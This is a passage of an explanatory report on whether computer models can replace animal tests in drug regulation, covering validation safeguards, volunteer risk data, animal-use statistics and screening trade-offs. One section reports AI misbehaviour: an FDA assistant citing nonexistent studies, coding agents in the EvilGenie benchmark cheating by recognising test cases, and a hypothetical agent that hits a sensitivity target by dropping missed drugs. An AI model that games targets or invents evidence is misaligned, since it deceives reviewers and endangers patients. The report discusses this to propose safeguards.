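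Even honest analysts can reach different answers from one dataset. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. A company with a similar range of reasonable analyses could submit the most favorable one.

Three safeguards deal with this problem, and they work best together:

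- **Preregistration.** The developer publicly records the question, data, model and measure of success before the analysis. Chekroud's team did this in 2016, more than seven years before publishing. For simulations it is weaker than for trials, since a company can try out its models in private and register the winner.
- **Locked models.** The developer freezes the model before seeing the test results, as CiPA's modellers did for heart rhythm. This prevents later adjustments but does not reveal how many other models the developer tried.
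- **Held-out data kept by a third party.** An outside body keeps the answers until developers have submitted their predictions. Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences did this with the Ames results it used to test QSAR models, and gave developers new chemicals in each round.

Held-out data provide the best protection because a company cannot train its model on answers it has never seen. This protection weakens if developers can submit repeatedly and see their score each time, because they gradually fit their models to the hidden answers. The third party therefore has to limit the number of attempts or keep adding data, which is expensive when each data point is a patient's outcome in a trial.

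### Errors in AI-written analysis

Language models can invent evidence as well as make wrong predictions. The FDA introduced an assistant called Elsa in June 2025 to help staff with tasks such as writing and summarising reports. The following month, CNN reported that employees had seen Elsa cite studies that did not exist and misrepresent real ones. Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's AI chief, acknowledged that Elsa could make things up, as other language models can. CNN did not link an invented study to any decision about a drug. Its report describes a 2025 system, so it is a poor guide to how often current models make such errors.

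The FDA has since expanded its use of AI. Bilodeau reports that in December 2025 the agency announced plans for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, to support its reviews of products before they go on sale. The number of AI uses the agency reported rose 148% between 2024 and 2025.

A false result in an analysis that an AI agent wrote and ran is harder to detect than an invented citation, which a reviewer can catch by looking for the study. In tests, some coding agents cheat, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that agents cheated far more on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, though only nine of its problems were ambiguous.

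In *EvilGenie*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 stood out among the models for cheating on the clear problems. Cheating showed no significant trend over time across all the models. It became less common among Anthropic's reasoning models, but the study could not rule out that it had only shifted to harder tasks. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

The benchmark is relevant because validating a drug model also gives an agent a score to reach, but it did not test drug submissions, so it cannot show how often an agent would falsify a toxicity analysis. An agent told to raise a model's sensitivity to 90% could do so by dropping the drugs the model misses. A company can guard against this by having separate staff rerun the analysis from the raw data and score the model on test cases the agent could not open.

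FDA's draft guidance on AI excludes AI that a company uses to draft a submission, provided that this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. This leaves a gap, because a drafting tool that invents a study or misreports a number does affect reliability, but the company may not know about the error.

### Reviewers who defer to a model, and models that change

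Human review protects patients only if reviewers notice when the model is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, very experienced radiologists chose the right rating 82% of the time. When it was wrong, they chose the right rating 46% of the time, and inexperienced radiologists 20%. FDA reviewers do a different job and have longer to think, so these figures may not apply to them. The agency could measure the effect by giving reviewers practice files with deliberate errors. It could also have them record their own judgement before they see the model's output.

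A model can also become unreliable after a regulator has reviewed it, sometimes because the patients change. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients and the alerts were no longer trustworthy (Finlayson et al., 2021). In other cases the software changes, for example when a supplier updates a language model that a company's analysis depends on.

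This matters less for a one-time prediction, such as whether an impurity damages DNA, provided the developer keeps the exact model version so that reviewers can reproduce the result. It matters more when a model stays in use, for instance to decide which trial participants can go home. FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI in medical devices covers plans in which the maker describes future updates, and how it will test them, before the device goes on sale. A similar plan would suit a drug model that its developer expects to update.

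### Which mistakes would a human trial catch?

A randomised trial reveals many of these failures because it measures what happens to patients, regardless of what the model predicted or how the company chose it.

| Mistake | Would a later randomised trial reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The model predicts a benefit that does not exist | Usually |
| The model misses a common harm that appears quickly | Usually |
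| The model misses a rare or slow harm | Often not |
| The model is wrong for one group of patients | Only if enough of them take part |
| The company submits only its most favourable simulation | Usually, if the predicted benefit is false |
| An AI assistant invents a supporting study | No, someone has to check the source |

Without a trial, mistakes it would usually catch could affect the approval decision. In the clearest example, modellers forecast a benefit from the heart drug pelacarsen, and only the trial showed that there was none. A trial that gives everyone the drug and uses forecasts in place of a control group would still reveal common, striking side effects, but it could not reliably expose a false benefit.

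There appears to be no publicly documented case of a patient being harmed because a regulator relied on misleading AI-generated evidence about a drug. This is only weak reassurance, because regulators have rarely based important decisions on such evidence alone, so it has had few chances to cause harm. Harm would also be hard to trace. Side-effect reports list the drug and the symptoms but not the model used to help justify the dose, and there may be no report at all when a patient gets worse on an ineffective drug.

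## Who would bear the risk if animal tests were dropped?

If developers dropped animal tests without an equally good replacement, volunteers in early human trials would face a higher risk of sudden harm, and later patients a higher risk of harm that takes months or years to appear. Fewer laboratory animals would suffer. Patients waiting for treatment could also gain if the replacement led developers to reject fewer good drugs.

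Volunteers agree to take part and are usually paid, but *Picking and Choosing Among Phase I Trials* (Fisher, Monahan and Walker, 2019) points out that healthy volunteers have no medical benefit to gain. Animals cannot consent, and patients who miss out on a good drug because it failed an animal test will probably never know it existed.

### What the ethical codes ask for

The judges who tried Nazi doctors after the Second World War set out ten conditions for experiments on people, now known as *The Nuremberg Code* (1949). Under the third, researchers should base an experiment on "the results of animal experimentation" and on knowledge of the disease, so that the expected results justify doing it. The code makes no exception for when another method would be more informative. At the time, researchers had few other ways to look for hidden dangers.

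The second condition is that an experiment should produce useful results "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". If a model can reliably answer a question, that counts against giving people a drug to answer it. The code therefore gives some support to replacing small human studies with dose models that have proved accurate.

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964), which guides doctors who do research on people, is more flexible. The current text, last revised in October 2024, requires researchers to rely on "adequate laboratory and, as appropriate, animal experimentation", and to respect the welfare of the animals they use. The 1975 version called for animal experiments without the qualifier "as appropriate", which the association added in 2000.

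A developer who skips an uninformative animal study can therefore comply with Helsinki, though arguably not with the literal wording of Nuremberg. Neither text is a drug law, so the difference has little practical effect. Both would rule out giving people a new drug without adequate evidence that the risk is justified. Helsinki adds that the search for knowledge can never take precedence over participants' rights and interests, which limits the risk researchers can impose on volunteers for the sake of future patients.

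### How often do volunteers suffer serious harm?

Serious harm is rare among healthy volunteers. In 2015, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues pooled 394 Phase 1 trials that Pfizer ran between 2004 and 2011. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, reports that 34 of 11,028 participants (0.31%) had a serious adverse event, such as one that was life-threatening or put them in hospital. The researchers linked 11 of these events to the drug and seven to study procedures. The other 16 had unrelated causes, such as dengue fever. No volunteer died or suffered a lasting disability because of an experimental drug.

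That is about one serious drug-related event for every 1,000 participants. More than 100,000 healthy people join such trials each year, so the same rate worldwide would mean about 100 events a year. No deaths were recorded, but by the rule of three, the death rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,700, or 27 deaths a year. The true figure is almost certainly much lower, since a death in such a trial makes international news, as the one in the BIA 10-2474 trial did.

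*A Meta-Analysis of Adverse Events in the Phase I Clinical Trials* covers 65 newer trials at a research unit in Leeds, England. Among 3,194 participants, there were 15 serious events from any cause, or about 0.5%. Trials that gave a drug to people for the first time had fewer adverse events than the others, probably because researchers start with doses they expect to have almost no effect.

Studies like these may undercount mild harms such as headaches, which are easier to hide than a hospital stay. A volunteer who reports a symptom can lose their place in the trial, and McManus and Fisher (2018), in *To Report or Not to Report*, describe a concern that some paid volunteers don't report symptoms.

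Some people also volunteer repeatedly. Pfizer's 11,028 trial places went to 4,620 people, so the risk of a serious drug-related event was about 1 in 400 per person over the whole period. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research* notes that researchers know little about the cumulative risk of taking part in many trials.

Cancer patients face much more danger than healthy volunteers. Many cancer drugs are too toxic to test in healthy people, so patients take them from Phase 1 onwards. In US trials for solid tumours between 2000 and 2019, about 0.7% of 13,847 patients died from causes that doctors considered at least possibly related to the treatment. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* reports a 2.1% rate of fatal drug-related events in trials with 4,604 patients. Unlike healthy volunteers, these patients may also benefit from the drugs.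 Tumours shrank or disappeared in roughly one in ten patients in both sets of trials.

Almost all these people took drugs that had already been through animal tests. The figures therefore show that Phase 1 trials are fairly safe for healthy volunteers with animal testing in place, but not how safe they would be without it. In the first section's example, a test reduced the toxic share of the drugs going forward from 10% to 2.4%. Dropping that test without replacing it would make a volunteer about four times as likely to receive a toxic drug.

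### How many animals does drug testing use?

Legally required drug tests use a small share of all laboratory animals but probably a large share of the dogs and monkeys. In 2024, laboratories in Great Britain carried out 315,290 procedures to meet legal testing requirements, according to Understanding Animal Research's *Animal research statistics for Great Britain, 2024*. About 148,000 of these (47%) were done under laws on human medicines, which is around 6% of the 2.64 million animal procedures that year. That count excludes earlier experiments on whether a drug might work, which the law does not require.

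The Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) reports a further fall to 2.54 million procedures, the lowest under the current 1986 law. But experiments on primates rose by 15% to 2,236, and those on dogs by 9% to 2,889. Legally required tests, mainly for the safety of medical and veterinary products, made up 88% of the primate experiments and 73% of the dog experiments. Replacing drug toxicity studies would therefore barely change the total, but it could spare many of the animals that people worry about most.

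The European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026) counts 8.08 million uses of animals in the European Union and Norway in 2023. Uses under human-medicines law numbered roughly 750,000 a year around 2020 and fell by 52% between 2018 and 2023. Fewer than 9% of all uses in 2023 caused severe suffering, down from nearly 11% in 2018.

The United States publishes no comparable total, because its Animal Welfare Act does not cover rats and mice bred for research.

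### Comparing two screens

A replacement for an animal test may be better in one way and worse in another. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs are dangerous, and a regulator must choose between two screening tests.

| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 70% | 90% |
| Dangerous drugs that reach volunteers | 10 | 20 |
| Safe drugs rejected | 270 | 90 |
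| Share of cleared drugs that are dangerous | 1.6% | 2.4% |

Switching from A to B would send 10 more dangerous drugs to volunteers and save 180 safe ones. B is therefore better only if one more dangerous drug reaching volunteers counts for less than 18 safe candidates lost. The general formula for this break-even number is

(gain in specificity × share of safe drugs) / (loss in sensitivity × share of dangerous drugs)

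In this case, the ratio is (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.1) = 18. If only 1% of candidates were dangerous, it would be 198, and if half were, it would be 2. The same two screens could therefore rank differently for two types of drug, even if the regulator's values stayed the same.

Most of the eighteen safe candidates would never become medicines. If six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter human trials win approval, the 180 extra candidates would produce about 12 new medicines. Dropping animal tests would then put roughly one more dangerous drug into Phase 1 for each additional medicine. Even that may overstate the gain, since companies can't afford to test every safe candidate and some of the 12 might be little better than existing drugs.

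A dangerous drug in Phase 1 might injure several volunteers or none, depending on the dose and how closely staff watch them. A reasonable regulator could choose B for a short toxicity study before a cautious first trial. But A looks much better for a birth-defect test, because human trials are unlikely to catch the 10 extra dangerous drugs before pregnant women take them.

The calculation leaves out the animals. If A is an animal study and B a computer model, anyone who cares about the animals should be willing to accept B at a break-even number somewhat above 18. If A is the model, it is better for both volunteers and animals, and its only disadvantage is the lost drugs.

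Volunteers should know which screen the regulator chose. Fisher and colleagues interviewed 178 healthy volunteers and found that they judge a trial's risks partly from what researchers tell them when asking for consent. If a model has replaced the usual animal study, researchers should say so in the consent form and explain what the model could have missed.

### What each side wants

Campaigners want the law to require a move away from animal tests. Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the FDA takes new steps* (2026) makes their most familiar argument, that over 90% of drugs that appear successful in animals fail in people. However, many of those failures are unrelated to safety tests.

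Rise for Animals makes a better argument when it complains that regulators demand validation only from new methods. Defenders of animal testing can cite decades of fairly safe Phase 1 trials as a track record. But researchers did not run similar trials without animal tests for comparison, so nobody knows how much the animal tests contributed to that safety.

ECEAE, a coalition of European campaign groups, complains that laboratories do not consistently use validated non-animal methods. The European Commission's figures partly support this. Animal tests for skin irritation and corrosion fell by only about 30% between 2018 and 2023, even though the EU bans animal tests that have a recognised alternative. Some of the remaining tests may involve substances that the alternatives cannot handle.

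A binding phase-out makes sense for tests like these. Chronic toxicity tests have no working replacement, so a deadline might force regulators to choose between exposing people to poorly tested drugs and delaying new treatments. The FDA Modernization Act 3.0, which Rise for Animals supports, would not impose a phase-out.

Drug companies want the freedom to choose a suitable method for each drug and clear rules about what FDA will accept. A company that can't predict the reviewers' decision has good reason to run the animal study anyway. Eglovitch reports that Amgen asked FDA for sample submissions and for advice on how evidence from one application could support another. Genentech asked why the FDA centre that handles cell and gene therapies had not signed the March 2026 draft. RAPS's *Stakeholders call for flexibility in guidance aimed at reducing animal testing* reports that laboratory-animal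 groups also asked for flexibility in FDA's guidance on cancer drugs.

The demands for detailed rules and for flexibility partly conflict, because detailed rules leave less room for unusual cases. Flexibility also makes it easier for a company to submit only its most favourable result, unless the FDA requires the company to disclose every safety test and model it ran.

Toxicologists and groups that defend animal research worry that the new methods miss effects that depend on the whole body. Chris Magee of Understanding Animal Research, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to annual statistics on scientific procedures on living animals 2025*, says that regulatory tests exist to stop products harming people, animals or the environment, and that alternatives have gradually reduced animal use since the mid-1970s.

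The concern about whole-body effects is most convincing for long studies, and less so when the test animal responds to the drug differently from people, as the monkeys given TGN1412 did.

Regulators prefer to judge the weight of evidence for each drug. Officials quoted in Fierce Biotech's *FDA, NIH pledge more flexibility and $150M investment for animal testing alternatives* said the FDA hopes to receive suitable non-animal data in place of animal data but does not expect to replace animal testing entirely. They said the agency can be more flexible when scientists already understand a drug's target well.

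This approach fits the evidence better than a single rule for all drugs, because the value of an animal study varies so much. But outsiders can't easily check the reviewers' judgement, and two teams could reach different conclusions from the same data. Reviewers also have a reason to be too cautious, since the public is more likely to blame them for an injured volunteer than for a lost drug.

Companies are cautious too. The FDA told Fierce Biotech that it had no plans to reward companies, for example with faster reviews, for submitting data from unfamiliar methods. The first company to use such methods therefore takes a risk that mostly benefits its competitors.

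### Submitting model and animal results together

One compromise is for developers to submit results from both the animal study and the new method until regulators have enough comparisons to drop the animal study. EMA already lets companies do this voluntarily, but it uses the new method's results to learn about the method, not to decide whether to approve the drug.

The main drawback is that no animals are spared and no time is saved while the comparison continues. To be confident that a model misses no more than 10% of dangerous drugs, the same rate as Screen A, a regulator would need it to catch about 30 out of 30, by the rule of three. If one candidate in ten is dangerous, finding 30 takes about 300 candidates. The FDA says a typical antibody programme uses 144 primates, so the comparison would use about 43,000 monkeys. At 50 programmes a year, it would take six years. If the model missed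 one dangerous drug, the comparison would need about 46 dangerous drugs instead of 30.

Comparing the model with animal tests uses extra monkeys only if the alternative is to drop the tests immediately. If regulators would keep requiring the tests anyway, the comparison adds little beyond the cost of running the model.

Regulators would also have to decide what to do when a model and an animal test disagree. If the model predicts severe harm and the animals stay well, researchers can't ignore the prediction, because the Nuremberg Code's fifth condition forbids almost any experiment that they have reason to believe will kill or disable someone. Rejecting every drug that either method flags would protect volunteers better than relying on one method, but patients would lose more good drugs. If Screens A and B made independent errors, this rule would let through only two dangerous drugs but reject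 333 safe ones. A further test or a lower starting dose is usually a better response to a conflict.

Much of the cost of checking computer models against animal studies is avoidable. Many models need only a drug's structure or existing measurements, so companies could run them on drugs whose animal studies finished years ago, while an outside body kept the results hidden from the modellers. This would use no new animals, but companies would have to share their records. New parallel studies would then be needed mainly for types of drug with few past examples.

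Regulators in different countries would also need to accept the same comparisons. RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* lists international harmonisation among the main difficulties still facing FDA's plan.

Parallel testing also needs a clear end. Rise for Animals objects to treating new methods as "complements" to animal tests, and running the two side by side indefinitely would justify that objection. Regulators could set in advance how many comparisons they need for each context of use and how well the model must perform before developers can stop the animal study. A model that met the target for one class of drugs could then replace the study for that class while testing continued for the others.
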